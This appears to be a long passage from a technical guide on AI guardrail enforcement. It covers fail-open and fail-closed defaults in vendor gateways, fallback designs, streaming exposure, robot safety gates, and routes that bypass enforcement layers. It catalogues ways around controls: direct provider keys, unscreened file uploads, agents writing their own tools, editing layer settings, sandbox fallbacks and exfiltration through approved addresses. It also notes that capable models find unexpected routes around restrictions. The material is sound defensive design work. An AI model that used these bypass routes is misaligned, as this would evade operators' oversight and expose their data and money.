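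TrueFoundry has three strategies. "Enforce" blocks a request if it violates a guardrail or if the check fails. "Enforce But Ignore On Error" blocks violations but lets a request through if the check fails. "Audit" lets everything through and records what the check found. In an earlier version of the same documentation, requests continued by default whenever a guardrail service failed. A customer who read only that version wouldn't know that TrueFoundry can now block requests when a check fails.

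Streaming, in which the user sees a reply as the model writes it, adds another kind of failure. To check a streamed reply, AISIX holds back some or all of it until the check has finished. Some of its checks can hold only a limited amount of text, by default 262,144 bytes (about 260,000 characters of plain English). If a reply exceeds the limit, AISIX fails closed by default. An operator who changes that setting may release text that has not been fully checked, even though every component is working.

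Acteon treats a timeout, a web error, an unreadable reply and a refusal by an overloaded provider as the same kind of failure. When it blocks an action for one of these reasons, it records that the guardrail was unavailable and includes the error, so an operator won't mistake an outage for a series of violations.

A "fail-closed" setting can do different things in different parts of a product. In the Prisma AIRS plugin, several hooks support the setting, and two of them stop a message outright. Another hook runs before the agent starts, and if its scan fails, it stores an artificial "block" result and adds a warning to the agent's context. A warning by itself doesn't stop a model, so a buyer would want to know which later component acts on the stored result.

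Some products handle timeouts separately from other errors, so a buyer can't infer how they respond to a slow server from how they respond to a server error. Hadrian, another gateway, has an `on_timeout` setting for input checks that run at the same time as the model. In its example configuration, the checks get one second, and a timeout blocks the request.

A library can also leave the decision to the customer's own code. Mend's guardrails library continues by default when a check fails to run, and marks the result so that the application can react. In strict mode it raises an error instead, which stops the request unless the application catches the error and continues.

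### Why vendors choose fail-open defaults

TrueFoundry calls "Enforce But Ignore On Error" the "safest default" because the check protects customers while it works, and an outage at the check's provider doesn't take their application down. "Safest" here refers mainly to uptime. If the check removes credit card numbers from prompts, this setting sends prompts to the model with any card numbers still in them whenever the check is down.

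The vendor also has an interest in this choice. TrueFoundry's built-in checks for personal data, harmful content and hijacking attempts currently run on services from Azure and OpenAI, and TrueFoundry may change those suppliers without notice. If these checks failed closed by default, each supplier's outage would look to customers like a TrueFoundry gateway outage.

The best argument for letting hooks fail open is that most of them may not be security checks. Developers also use hooks to tidy code, send notifications or keep logs, and a broken notification shouldn't stop an agent from working. Some existing hooks exit with code 1 to give a warning. If Anthropic made every unexpected exit code block the action, those hooks would start blocking actions they were only meant to warn about.

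A first-time user also judges a product by whether it works. If the product fails closed by default, one wrong path in a configuration file stops every matching command, and the user may blame the product or delete the hook. The same mistake causes no visible trouble if the product fails open.

The main objection to a fail-open default is that it reverses a developer's decision without the developer's consent. Anyone who writes a hook to deny dangerous commands has already decided that those commands shouldn't run. The developer could change the default, but only after learning that it exists. In the case Mercer describes, the developer had set up eleven separate checks, so the problem was not a lack of interest in security.

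A vendor could let hooks that only observe fail open, and require that a hook that can deny an action specify whether it fails open or closed before it will load. `PreToolUse` hooks can serve either purpose, so Claude Code can't reliably infer the right setting from the event alone. Asking the hook's author would solve this, but would add a line to the configuration.

Anthropic has been moving some defaults toward failing closed. On 14 October 2026 it changed plugin hooks so that Claude Code refuses an action if the hook can't receive it or return an answer. On 6 November it changed auto mode, in which a classifier judges tool calls in place of the user. In some installations that don't share usage data, Claude Code now asks the user or denies the call if the server can't check it. Ordinary script hooks still fail open by default.

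### Questions for a vendor

"Does your product fail open or closed?" is too broad to get a reliable answer. A buyer will learn more from these questions:

1. What happens to the request if the check crashes, times out, returns an error, returns something unreadable or never starts? Ask for five answers, each with the settings as they are on the day of installation.
2. Does the option that makes a check fail closed apply to this type of check, at this point in the process? Which version introduced it, and what does an older version do with it?
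3. How long does the product wait for a verdict, and how often does it retry?
4. Are there separate settings for input, output and tool calls? What happens to a streamed reply that is too long to hold back, and which kinds of traffic does the product not screen at all?
5. After a failed check, do any other rules still apply to the request?
6. Who finds out about the failure? The user, the application and the operator may each need a different message, and the log should separate "denied" from "could not check".
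7. Which outside companies does the check depend on, and can the vendor change them without telling customers?
8. Can the vendor demonstrate the answer to the first question? For a Claude Code hook, Anthropic gives a test that takes a minute: point the hook at a script that doesn't exist, ask Claude to list the files in a folder, and see whether the list appears.

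## Deciding what the system does instead of the blocked action

Even a product that reliably blocks a tool call when its check fails needs a fallback, which is what the system does in place of the normal check or the blocked action. The shop's customer is still waiting for an answer about the kettle. Stopping is also safe only if the system stops in a safe state, and a robot arm may stop while holding a heavy box above someone's workbench.

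### What stopping can guarantee

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a program's steps and halt the program before a forbidden one. A policy is a safety property if every execution σ that violates it has some finite beginning σ[..*i*] that violates it however the program continues. "Never refund more than 200 euros" is a safety property because once the agent has made a 300-euro refund, nothing it does later can undo the violation.

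"Every customer with an approved refund gets the money" is not a safety property. However long the customer has waited, the payment could still arrive, so a monitor can never detect a definite violation. Schneider gives the example of a seller who takes payment for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but the seller can comply by doing nothing.

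This result explains why failing closed can look better in theory than in practice. Halting a program never breaks a policy that a monitor of this kind can enforce, so a system that does nothing always complies. Stopping does harm by breaking promises to customers, which a list of prohibited actions doesn't cover.

Halting can't enforce every safety property. Suppose nobody may wait more than ten seconds for a resource. A violation is easy to recognize, but halting the program can't prevent one, because time keeps passing. A robot that must brake within half a second has the same problem.

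Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, studied monitors that can also suppress an action or insert one. In one of their examples, a program acquires a resource, uses it and releases it, and the policy allows only one use. If the program tries a second use, the monitor has three options:

| What the monitor does | Resulting actions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Halts the program | Acquire, use | The resource is still in use |
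| Suppresses the second use | Acquire, use, release | The resource is free, and the program finishes |
| Inserts a release, then halts the program | Acquire, use, release | The resource is free |

Suppression and insertion help here because the monitor has information about how the program normally continues. They add nothing if the program can take any action in any order and the monitor must pass on each action of a compliant program immediately and unchanged. Ligatti and colleagues proved that, under those conditions, all these monitors enforce exactly the safety properties.

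Inserting an action becomes useful again when repeating it is harmless, such as closing a file that is already closed. An AI agent resembles the unrestricted program because it can call its tools in almost any order. A designer who wants the enforcement point to clean up after an agent should therefore make the cleanup steps safe to repeat.

Ligatti and colleagues also note that a monitor can't insert an action if it lacks the necessary password or key, or can't act in time. A fallback therefore needs its own credentials before an outage starts.

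### Options between open and closed

If the shop's refund check or one of its content checks is down, the shop has at least six options besides letting everything through or refusing everything.

| Fallback | Example | What it needs during the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Ask the decision point again, or ask a replica | Enough time, and a decision point that has recovered |
| Simpler local check | Use a small classifier on the shop's own server | A loaded model, capacity for all the traffic, and a threshold that somebody has tested |
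| Rules without a model | Allow refunds of up to 20 euros on recent orders | The rules and the order facts, stored locally |
| Read-only operation | Let the agent look up orders but not change them | A correct list of tools that only read, and credentials that can't write |
| Holding the action for a person | Put the refund in a queue for staff | A queue that survives restarts, staff on duty, and a way for them to see the facts and act |
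| Fixed reply | Send the customer a prewritten message | Text that the enforcement point can send without the model or the failed check |

A retry helps when one verdict gets lost at random. But if the decision point is down for an hour, three attempts with a two-second limit each just keep the customer waiting for six seconds.

Local rules and simpler checks keep part of the service running, but an attacker who can overload the main check can choose when these weaker checks apply. The shop should so limit its total loss as well as the size of each refund. With a limit of 20 euros per refund and 50 refunds an hour, it can lose at most 1,000 euros an hour, even if every claim is fraudulent. The enforcement point has to count the refunds itself, and if the shop runs several enforcement points, each needs its own share of the 50.

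An agent in read-only mode can still leak data. For example, it can include a customer's home address in the URL of a web page it requests. Read-only mode is a reasonable fallback when the refund rules are unavailable, but it does little when the scan for other customers' data fails, because the agent can still read that data and repeat it.

Holding actions for a person works well at low volume. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* sends ambiguous or high-impact decisions to people by default, and gives the example of a purchasing agent that needs human approval above 5,000 euros. In normal operation, such a rule might send staff a few cases a day. During an outage, they get every case that the failed check would have decided. If 2 percent of the shop's 10,000 hourly requests are refunds, that is 200 cases an hour, which would occupy ten people full time at three minutes per case.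 If the order database failed, the staff can't look up the price either. The queue also needs a rule for cases that nobody reaches, and approving them automatically would make the check fail open after a delay.

A fixed reply has to be true whatever state the system is in. For example, "No money has moved" is false if the payment went out just before the connection failed. The system can safely send "We have your request and will email you tomorrow" if the request is in a durable queue that somebody will work through.

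The agent also needs an accurate message. If the enforcement point returns only "denied", the agent may tell the customer that the shop has rejected the claim. A message such as "check unavailable, refund queued" lets the agent explain the delay.

The shop can combine these options. It could retry once, apply the 20-euro rule to small refunds, queue the larger ones and send those customers the fixed reply.

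### Text that the user has already seen

An enforcement point can suppress text only before the user sees it. If a streamed reply contains another customer's address, deleting it from the screen a moment later doesn't undo the disclosure.

Suppose the model writes an 800-token reply at 80 tokens a second. The output check normally takes 0.3 seconds, and the enforcement point stops waiting for it after two seconds. The designer can hold the whole reply until it passes the check, hold and check it in pieces, or show the text while the check runs.

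| Method | First text appears after | Unchecked text shown if the check hangs |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole reply | 10.3 seconds | None |
| Hold pieces of 40 tokens | 0.8 seconds | None |
| Check alongside | Almost no delay | 160 tokens |

If the check fails, the number of tokens exposed is the writing speed multiplied by the time limit, so 80 × 2 = 160 tokens, or roughly 120 English words. That is more than enough for an address or a card number. These tokens get out even if the check fails closed, because the system keeps sending text until the time limit passes. If the check fails open, the rest of the reply also goes out unchecked. Even a working check lets about 24 tokens through before it returns a result if it runs while the model is writing.

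A shorter time limit exposes less unchecked text but discards more slow verdicts. A designer can avoid that trade-off by having the system pause the display before it gives up on the check. If the display pauses after half a second without a verdict and the enforcement point waits another second and a half, the user sees only 40 tokens, and no additional verdicts count as missing.

Holding pieces is a good compromise for many checks, but this reply then needs 20 verdicts, and if any one of them is lost, the reply stops partway. A violation can also be split between two pieces, as when one ends with the first half of a card number and the next begins with the second half. The system can catch most short violations of this kind by holding back the last few tokens of each piece until the check has seen what follows.

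Cutting a reply short can also do harm. "Take two tablets every four hours" is dangerous without the next sentence, "Never take more than eight a day." When the enforcement point stops a reply partway, it should add a fixed notice that the answer is incomplete. For medical instructions, holding the whole reply until it has been checked may be worth the ten-second wait.

Tool calls don't require this compromise, because nobody needs to read a refund request while the model is writing it. The enforcement point can wait for the complete call and a decision on whether to allow it.

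### An agent stopped mid-task

Suppose the kettle refund takes four steps. The agent locks the order so that nobody else can refund it, reserves 150 euros, pays the customer and sends a confirmation. The decision point approves the refund, then crashes after the agent has reserved the money but before paying the customer.

If every tool call needs a verdict and the check fails closed, the agent can't pay the refund, which is what the designer intended. But it also can't unlock the order or release the money reserved for the refund, so the shop can't use that money even though the customer hasn't received it. The designer therefore has to decide beforehand which steps may go ahead without a new verdict.

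| Possible next step | Authorize in advance? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Look up whether a payment went out | Yes | It changes nothing |
| Release the reservation | Yes, if this task made it and no payment went out | It restores the earlier state, and repeating it does no harm |
| Unlock the order | Yes, after releasing the reservation | Unlocking it sooner could let a second refund start while the first is unresolved |
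| Tell the customer about the delay | Yes, with fixed text | It makes no promise that depends on the missing verdict |
| Pay the customer | No | The payment may be impossible to recover |
| Take back a payment | No | It takes money from a customer, so a person should decide |

The enforcement point has to store these permissions locally, along with a credential that can release reservations but can't make payments. It also needs its own record of the completed steps, because the agent may have crashed or may misreport them.

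An expiry time on the reservation is simpler if the payment service supports one. The service could release the money automatically after 30 minutes. If the decision point recovers within ten minutes, the agent can still use the reservation.

The situation is harder if the connection fails just after the agent sends the payment. The agent doesn't know whether the customer has the money, so paying again and releasing the reservation are both risky. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording such an action as pending, with an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the payment service recognize a repeated request and avoid paying twice. If the service doesn't support these keys, the shop may not discover a duplicate payment until it reconciles its accounts.

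### Rechecking an old approval

Suppose the decision point comes back at 9:40, and the refund it approved at 9:00 is still waiting. Meanwhile, the customer has phoned the shop, and a clerk has overridden the lock and refunded the kettle by hand. If the agent resumes where it stopped, it will refund the customer a second time, using an approval that was correct at 9:00 but no longer is.

Bhadane and colleagues distinguish an approval from an allowance. An approval is a recorded decision by a person or an authorized agent. An allowance is the system's current permission to act on that decision. In their example, an insurance agent may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves one for $4,800, but a revised estimate of $7,200 arrives before the payment. The approval stays on record, but the allowance lapses and the claim goes to a senior reviewer.

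The controller, which issues allowances, records every fact and rule version it used for each decision. If any of them changes, the allowance lapses permanently, even if the change is later reversed. The payment software checks the allowance again immediately before paying, and no relevant change may enter the log between that check and the payment.

This guarantee depends on every relevant change reaching the log before the action, which may not happen after an outage. The shop should therefore load the events it missed, recheck the approvals, and only then release the waiting actions. If it rechecked first, the decision point would still use the facts from 9:00 and approve the second refund.

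Bhadane and colleagues tested the design by replaying 42 invented cases, in which later events invalidated 15 approvals. The design caught all 15, holding 14 actions before they went out and compensating for one that had already taken effect. A comparison system that never rechecked its approvals caught none. This shows the mechanism works as specified, but the researchers wrote both the rules and the cases. They acknowledge that a system that applied the current policy just before each action would also catch many of these changes. Their design adds a record of which approval the system is relying on and why it was valid.

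Rechecking also creates work. The system sent 14 of 43 proposed actions to a person, compared with 5 for the system that never rechecked. It can create even more if any change to a case cancels the allowance. In a separate test with many irrelevant events, that broader rule led to 74 new decisions, while a rule that tracked only the relevant facts led to none. The narrower rule is safe only if the designer has listed every fact that matters. If the shop's list left out refunds made by hand, the kettle payment would go through.

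### Robots

If an outage happens while a robot is moving, cutting off its commands may be more dangerous than letting it finish the movement. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a gate that checks a robot's actions against a mission signed by its operator. The gate fails closed for ordinary mission actions, rejecting them if the mission has expired, its information about the robot's state is out of date or the policy checker crashes.

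Chepuri and Srivastava treat emergency actions separately. An operator can authorize a small set in advance, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position or asking a person for help. Each is allowed only under narrow conditions on the robot's state, because opening a gripper may free a trapped hand in one situation and drop a heavy load on someone in another. The robot must never carry out the language model's raw command if the gate crashes, so commands must have no way to reach the motors without passing through the gate.

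The emergency actions have their own dependencies. A robot can't return to a safe position if it can't determine its location, and it can't send a request for help over a failed network. At least one emergency action should therefore work with only the robot's own hardware.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader layer between an AI agent and a robot. The layer checks each action before the robot performs it and can modify the action, for example by reducing the speed near people. A watcher then monitors the movement, and a recovery manager can retry the action, return the robot to an earlier state or hand control to a person.

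If this layer crashes or stops responding, the design fails closed and halts all actions. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that halting may cause failures in time-critical work, and recommend redundancy and watchdogs, which detect when a component has stopped responding. For reflexes such as avoiding a collision, they prefer protection in the low-level controller or the hardware, which can keep working while the layer above is down.

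They tested the layer only in simulation:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized actions stopped before they started | 96.2% |
| Violations detected during movement | 61.3% |
| People detected too close to the robot | 24.8% |
| Successful returns to an earlier state | 53.3% |

The detection figures are of little use for predicting how real sensors would perform, because the researchers set the probability that the simulated watcher notices a violation. That probability averages 60 percent across the test environments, so the 61.3 percent result mostly reproduces the setting. The figure for people is low because the watcher ignores them except in the environment meant for shared spaces. The rollback figure is more useful to a designer. It is partly explained by some actions having no reverse, so a fallback that relies on undoing the last movement needs another fallback for when that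 is impossible.

Qin and colleagues also removed one component at a time, which resembles a partial outage. Without the watcher, the layer still stopped 97.2 percent of unauthorized actions before they started, but every violation that began during a movement continued. Without the recovery manager, the recovery success rate fell from 93 to 31 percent. Without the component that asks for human approval, every high-risk request that needed approval went ahead without it. A layer that fails closed when all of it crashes can therefore still let prohibited actions through when it loses one component.

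### Data centers and networks

Large infrastructure often can't simply stop, because its customers depend on it continuously. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) proposes a system in which AI agents manage computing, cooling, power and optical networks. A digital twin (a simulation of the real equipment) must validate an action before it goes ahead. The validation lapses if the infrastructure changes before the action takes place.

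If the digital twin is down, the agents may take only actions that don't increase power use, move workloads or change network routes. The operator sets these limits in advance and reviews them periodically. All other actions wait until the twin is back up. If the agents lose contact with the component that coordinates them, they freeze at the last configuration that worked for all of them together.

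Cruzes handles missing measurements according to risk. For a quantity that changes slowly, the system can use a forecast with a wider margin of error. For a safety-critical one, it assumes a cautious value. If no safe substitute exists, it holds the decisions that depend on the measurement.

A preset range keeps routine work going, but the one Cruzes describes could allow a harmful action or block a useful one. Switching off a cooling pump meets all three conditions, since it reduces power use and moves no workloads, but it could overheat the servers. And if the cooling fails while the twin is down, moving workloads to another site might be the best response, but the agents would have to wait. An operator could address the first problem by listing the permitted actions individually, as Chepuri and Srivastava do for robots. To address the second, the operator could authorize one tested evacuation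 plan in advance, with a trigger temperature and a destination that has reserved capacity.

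## Making sure no path goes around the enforcement layer

A fallback starts only after a component detects that a verdict is missing. In a bypass, no component checks for one, so refunds can go around the shop's refund check even when it is working normally, logs no errors and is set to fail closed.

A bypass also tends to last longer than an outage. People notice when a check goes down, but a route without a check still works, so nobody complains. Suppose a share *b* of requests takes such a route, and the check on the main route is down for a share *u* of the time. If the check fails open, the unchecked share of all requests is *b* + (1 − *b*)*u*. With *b* at 2 percent and *u* at 0.1 percent, that is about 2.1 percent, and making the check fail closed only reduces it to 2 percent. The requests that take the unchecked route may also be worse than average, because anyone who wants to avoid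 the check will choose that route.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation rules out such routes, but a designer has to find them first.

### How requests get around the layer

The simplest bypass is a direct call to the model. A developer who has a model provider's key can skip the company's gateway, often for an innocent reason such as finishing a prototype. The gateway then can't filter, limit or log the call. Sasidharan and colleagues give this as one reason for building PayPal's gateway. When each application connects to providers directly, long-lived keys spread across the company, and nobody can revoke them from one place.

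Other requests do pass through the gateway but use a feature that its checks don't cover, such as file uploads or live audio.

Some actions never become a tool call the layer can examine. If an agent is allowed to run code, the tool-call gate receives one request to run a script, which may then contact several services. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes its own function for sending email instead of using the email tool the company controls. An agent needn't be malicious to do this. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes that more capable models are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often around restrictions nobody thought to write down.

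Finally, the agent or the user may be able to switch the layer off, for example by editing its configuration file. A hook that fails to start has the same effect by accident. Kaptein and colleagues call compliance "voluntary" if the agent itself calls the policy engine and could skip the call, and "enforced" if no action can run without passing through the engine. They argue that only enforced compliance can support a guarantee.

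### Unscreened routes in AISIX

According to API7's *Guardrail Behavior*, the company's gateway, AISIX, runs no guardrail when someone uploads, lists, downloads or deletes a file, whichever guardrails the operator has attached. An uploaded file leaves the gateway unchanged, even if a guardrail would refuse the same text in a chat message. Choosing between failing open and failing closed makes no difference for files, because no guardrail runs that could fail.

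An operator who measures unscreened traffic by counting recorded bypasses would miss all of these file requests. When a guardrail fails open, AISIX normally writes the reason on the request's usage record. A file request also gets a usage record, but its guardrail fields are empty.

AISIX screens the requests that start a batch or fine-tuning job. In OpenAI's interface, which has the same routes, such a request mostly names a file that the caller uploaded earlier. The prompts or training examples are in that file, so screening the request wouldn't screen them.

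API7 documents several other gaps:

- AISIX doesn't scan the reasoning that a model generates before its answer. Earlier versions scanned it on three routes, so upgrading narrowed the coverage.
- In live sessions, AISIX checks text but passes binary data, such as audio, without a content check.
- A guardrail attached to one model doesn't run when a request addresses a group that contains the model.
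- A guardrail attached to all of a provider's models stops covering one of them if somebody later gives that model its own entry.
- A guardrail attached to nothing inspects nothing. This can happen when someone deletes the team or key it was attached to.

The last three gaps can result from routine changes by people who don't know that the changes affect a guardrail. In the last case, the dashboard shows the guardrail as "Not attached" and the gateway logs one warning. For files, API7 advises customers to screen the content before it reaches the gateway. Customers of vendors that publish less detail would have to find such gaps by testing.

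### Keys that only the gateway holds

A designer can prevent many bypasses by making requests fail unless they go through the layer. PayPal does this for model calls with brokered credentials. The caller presents only an internal credential to a gateway, which checks that the caller may use the model, then obtains the provider's credential and uses it on the caller's behalf. The gateway never gives the provider's credential to the caller, so a developer who contacts the provider directly has no credential to log in with.

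In Sasidharan and colleagues' design, the gateway fetches secrets from a managed store at runtime instead of keeping them in code or fixed configuration files. For cloud-hosted models, it uses the identity the cloud platform gives the gateway program. For business applications, it uses a short-lived credential limited to the application that made the request.

Claude Code can do something similar for credentials on a developer's computer. According to Anthropic, it can give a shell command a placeholder instead of a password, and a proxy substitutes the real value only in requests to permitted addresses. This protects only the credentials that someone has listed. If a company using Claude Code has set it to mask part of a file and it finds no matching text, the command can read the real file by default.

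Brokered credentials prevent applications from bypassing the gateway only if the company also revokes the applications' old keys. They don't stop employees from using personal accounts. They also don't help with gaps inside the gateway, because a request on an unscreened route still gets the credential. PayPal's gateway covers calls to models, and a separate platform covers tools. The shop would likewise have to keep the payment service's password away from the agent.

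### Refusing other outbound connections

An agent that has its own key, or an attacker's, can still send data out if the network allows it. The company can prevent this by blocking all outbound connections that don't go through a proxy it controls.

Claude Tag, which lets teams use Claude in Slack channels, shows how this works with brokered credentials. Each conversation runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains none of the company's stored credentials. According to Anthropic, the proxy treats most outbound requests in one of three ways:

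| What the request matches | What the proxy does |
|---|---|
| A rule for a stored credential | Adds the credential and sends the request |
| Only an allowed address | Sends the request without a credential |
| Neither | Blocks the request |

Requests to GitHub go through a different proxy, which ignores the list of allowed addresses and checks which code repositories an administrator has granted access to. An administrator who reviewed only the address list would miss this route. Direct messages are another exception if the sender has connected a personal Claude account, because the work then runs on that account and uses the sender's own connections to other services.

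On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox runs each command in its own network, which connects to the outside only through a proxy. A program that ignores the proxy settings can't reach any outside address, even an allowed one.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands and the programs they start. File and web tools, hooks and local MCP servers run outside it. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it. Claude may also retry a failed command outside the sandbox, subject to the session's approval rules. Anthropic provides a setting to prevent each of these fallbacks. A company that wants to isolate everything can run the whole Claude Code process in a container or virtual machine.

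Data can leave through an approved address. An outside party reported one such case to Anthropic, in which data left another product because the proxy checked only the destination. Anthropic concluded that approving an address allows every function available there, including any that accept uploads. It fixed the problem with a proxy that passes requests to that address only if they carry the session's own token. For the shop, allowing a general file-sharing site would be much riskier than allowing a service that only returns delivery times.

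### Permissions that the tool checks

The service that carries out an action can also refuse any call without proof of a recent approval. SANE's switches did this with packets. In the shop, the decision point could approve the kettle refund by signing a message that contains the agent's identity, the order number, the amount of 150 euros, an expiry time one minute away and a unique number. The payment service would check the signature, compare the message with the call, and record the unique number so that nobody could use the approval twice.

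A script would then fail if it contacted the payment service directly, reused an old permission or changed the amount. If the decision point went down, the refund check would fail closed. Refunds would stop on every route once the last permissions expired, including routes that bypass the tool-call gate.

Many outside services accept only their own keys and can't check such a message. A proxy can check it for them if only the proxy holds the key. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy like this for Git, which developers use to store and share code. The agent has a limited credential that works only with the proxy. The proxy checks the credential and the content of each operation, for example whether it changes only the permitted branch, and then adds the real GitHub token.

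The signed tokens that PayPal's internal platforms use are broader than single-action permissions. They don't approve a particular request, so a thief could use one for anything the named user may do until it expires, although the gateway still checks each request against its policy. Single-action permissions give a thief less to use, but the agent needs a new one for every step, which makes it more dependent on the decision point.

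### ActPlane's rules in the operating system

A script that avoids the tool-call gate still needs the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, start other programs and make network connections. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts an enforcement point there. Before the agent starts, a privileged program loads the enforcement engine and its rules into the Linux kernel. The agent can later add stricter rules for itself and its sub-agents, but it can't weaken the ones loaded earlier.

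ActPlane tracks information with labels. Suppose the shop labels its customer file. Any process that reads the file gets the label, and so do any files that process writes and programs it starts. A rule can then block outside connections by any labeled process, even if one script reads the file and another tries to send the data an hour later. Rules can also depend on the order of events, as in "don't commit code unless the tests have passed since the last edit".

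A rule can block an operation beforehand, kill the process afterwards, or notify the agent without stopping it. Killing the process comes too late for an action such as a payment.

Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from the instruction files of real software projects. For each rule, an AI agent wrote two work sessions that followed the rule and three that broke it. One violation was direct, one went through a script, and one was hidden in a file that looked harmless. The researchers replayed all 190 sessions under five systems and let the agent continue for up to five steps after each replay.

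| System | Correct outcomes | Violations corrected (of 114) | Compliant sessions wrongly interrupted (of 76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model judging each tool call | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| Pattern rules on tool calls | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

The systems that examined tool calls handled direct violations about as well as ActPlane did but corrected almost none of the hidden ones. This supports enforcing some rules below the agent.

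The 75.8 percent figure partly measures the agent's cooperation, because a violation counted as corrected only if the agent complied after the intervention. It therefore isn't the share of attacks that ActPlane would stop. ActPlane detected about three-quarters of violations with or without explanations, but agents complied after 97.7 percent of detections when it explained the rule and only 31.4 percent when it didn't. Also, in the larger set of 607 rules from which the 38 came, 66 percent of the clauses only notify. Detection rose to 94.7 percent after an agent revised the rules once using evidence from the missed violations, but the researchers measured this on the same sessions.

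A second test, closer to prevention, used 361 workplace tasks that tempt an agent into harmful side effects, such as leaking passwords. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks. ActPlane, using rules that another agent wrote from the task descriptions alone, stopped the harm before it was complete in 78 of those tasks (74 percent). It also intervened in 16 percent of the tasks that the agent had completed safely without it.

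In the 28 unsafe tasks that ActPlane missed, the harm was in a chat message or the content of a file, or it took place inside another service. ActPlane would have the same limits in the shop, where it could detect a process connecting to the payment service but couldn't distinguish a refund of 150 euros from one of 15,000. A rule that names a program also doesn't match a different program that does the same job, although ActPlane can still detect that program's file and network operations.

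ActPlane's overhead is modest. With 32 rules loaded and none triggered, it slowed a replayed agent session by 1.9 percent. The slowdown reached 8.4 percent in a demanding test that compiled the Linux kernel.

### Settings that only an administrator can change

These controls don't help if the agent or the user can turn them off. In Claude Code, a company can deploy managed settings, which take precedence over developer and project settings. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* also describes settings that limit Claude Code to the company's permission rules or restrict which hooks run. When its file protections are on, the sandbox prevents the agent's shell commands from changing the files that hold Claude Code's settings and hooks.

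A developer with administrator rights on the computer can still edit the managed file. Managed settings also apply only to Claude Code, so a developer can avoid them by calling the model from another program, unless credentials are brokered.

The way a company delivers its settings can also leave gaps. Settings stored on a developer's computer don't reach sessions that Anthropic hosts in the cloud, and settings from Anthropic's server don't reach Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. A company that uses both cloud sessions and Cowork therefore needs both delivery methods. But if one computer receives settings from several sources, Claude Code by default uses the highest-ranked source and ignores most of what the others contain, so splitting a policy between sources leaves part of it unenforced unless an administrator turns on merging.

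### Agents that run code

Kaptein and colleagues list full coverage of agents that run code as an open problem. Interception works only if the agent stays within the environment that the layer controls, and they describe that condition as an unproven assumption about the architecture.

If the enforcement layer fails to record a step, its decisions about later steps can also be wrong. Kaptein and colleagues define a policy as a function π(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ) that gives the probability that a proposed action *s*\* breaks the policy. *A* is the agent, *P* is the list of steps it has taken so far, and Σ is information shared across all agents. Suppose the policy forbids sending outside email after reading confidential data. If a script reads the data and the layer doesn't record it, that step is missing from *P*, so the layer checks the email and approves it.

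Their main reply is to restrict code execution or sandbox it. They also suggest that the sandbox could report each operation inside a script as a separate step. ActPlane partly does this, but connecting such reporting to a policy engine remains unsolved. Many agents don't need to run code. The shop's refund agent, for example, needs a few tools and no command line, so removing code execution closes the route with almost no loss of function.

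A coding agent can't work that way. Putting the whole agent in a virtual machine limits what it can reach, but Anthropic warns that any permitted outbound connection can still leak data the agent can read. Isolation also makes the agent harder to monitor. Companies that evaluated Claude Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators export event logs afterwards, which it acknowledges isn't the same as live monitoring.

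### The gateway as a target

A gateway that holds every credential is an attractive target for attackers. Sasidharan and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the gateway has to meet the security standard required for the most sensitive work it handles.

Suppose 200 applications each hold one key, and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in a year. On average two keys leak a year, and the chance of at least one leak is 87 percent. If one gateway holds all 200 keys and has the same 1 percent chance of a break-in, the average is still two keys a year, but with a 1 percent chance of losing all 200 and a 99 percent chance of losing none. Centralizing therefore reduces the expected number of lost keys only if the gateway is better protected than a typical application. That is plausible, because a company can concentrate its security staff on one system, but losing every key at once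 may be far worse than 200 separate leaks.

A company can limit the damage by using short-lived credentials and keeping long-lived ones in a separate store, as PayPal and Claude Tag do. It can also run a separate gateway for its most sensitive work. Designers should be wary of writing their own security components, because in Anthropic's experience widely used isolation software has been dependable, and the piece that failed was a proxy Anthropic had built itself.

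Teams may also want a spare provider key for when the gateway is down. That key bypasses the gateway, so it should expire quickly, and getting it should require a second person's approval.

### Listing every route

A diagram of the enforcement layer is a poor starting point for finding bypasses because it shows only the routes that somebody planned. It is better to start from the effects and work backwards:

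1. List the effects that matter, such as money moving, data leaving the company or a reply reaching a customer.
2. For each effect, find every credential that can cause it and every place where that credential is stored.
3. Trace each one back to the model through tools, scripts, uploaded files, other agents and scheduled jobs.
4. Name the control that makes the route fail without a verdict, and who can switch that control off.

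Part of the shop's list might look like this:

| Route from model to effect | Control that closes it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent calls the refund tool | The tool-call gate | Wrong verdicts |
| A script or another agent calls the payment service | The payment service requires a signed permission | Theft of the signing key |
| An application calls the model provider directly | Only the gateway has provider keys, and the network blocks other connections to the provider | Personal accounts on private devices |
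| A customer's file goes to the model through the gateway | The shop scans the file before uploading it, or disables uploads | Content that the scan misses |
| The agent puts customer data in a web request | The network allows only listed addresses | Data sent to a listed address |
| The agent or a developer edits the layer's settings | Only administrators can change them | Developers with administrator rights |

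If no control closes a route, the shop has to remove the route or have a named person accept the risk. It also needs to update the list whenever someone adds a tool, changes a model's name or upgrades the gateway. For example, a shop that relied on AISIX to scan a model's reasoning would have lost that check in an upgrade without changing any of its own settings.

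## Testing, monitoring and recovering the enforcement layer

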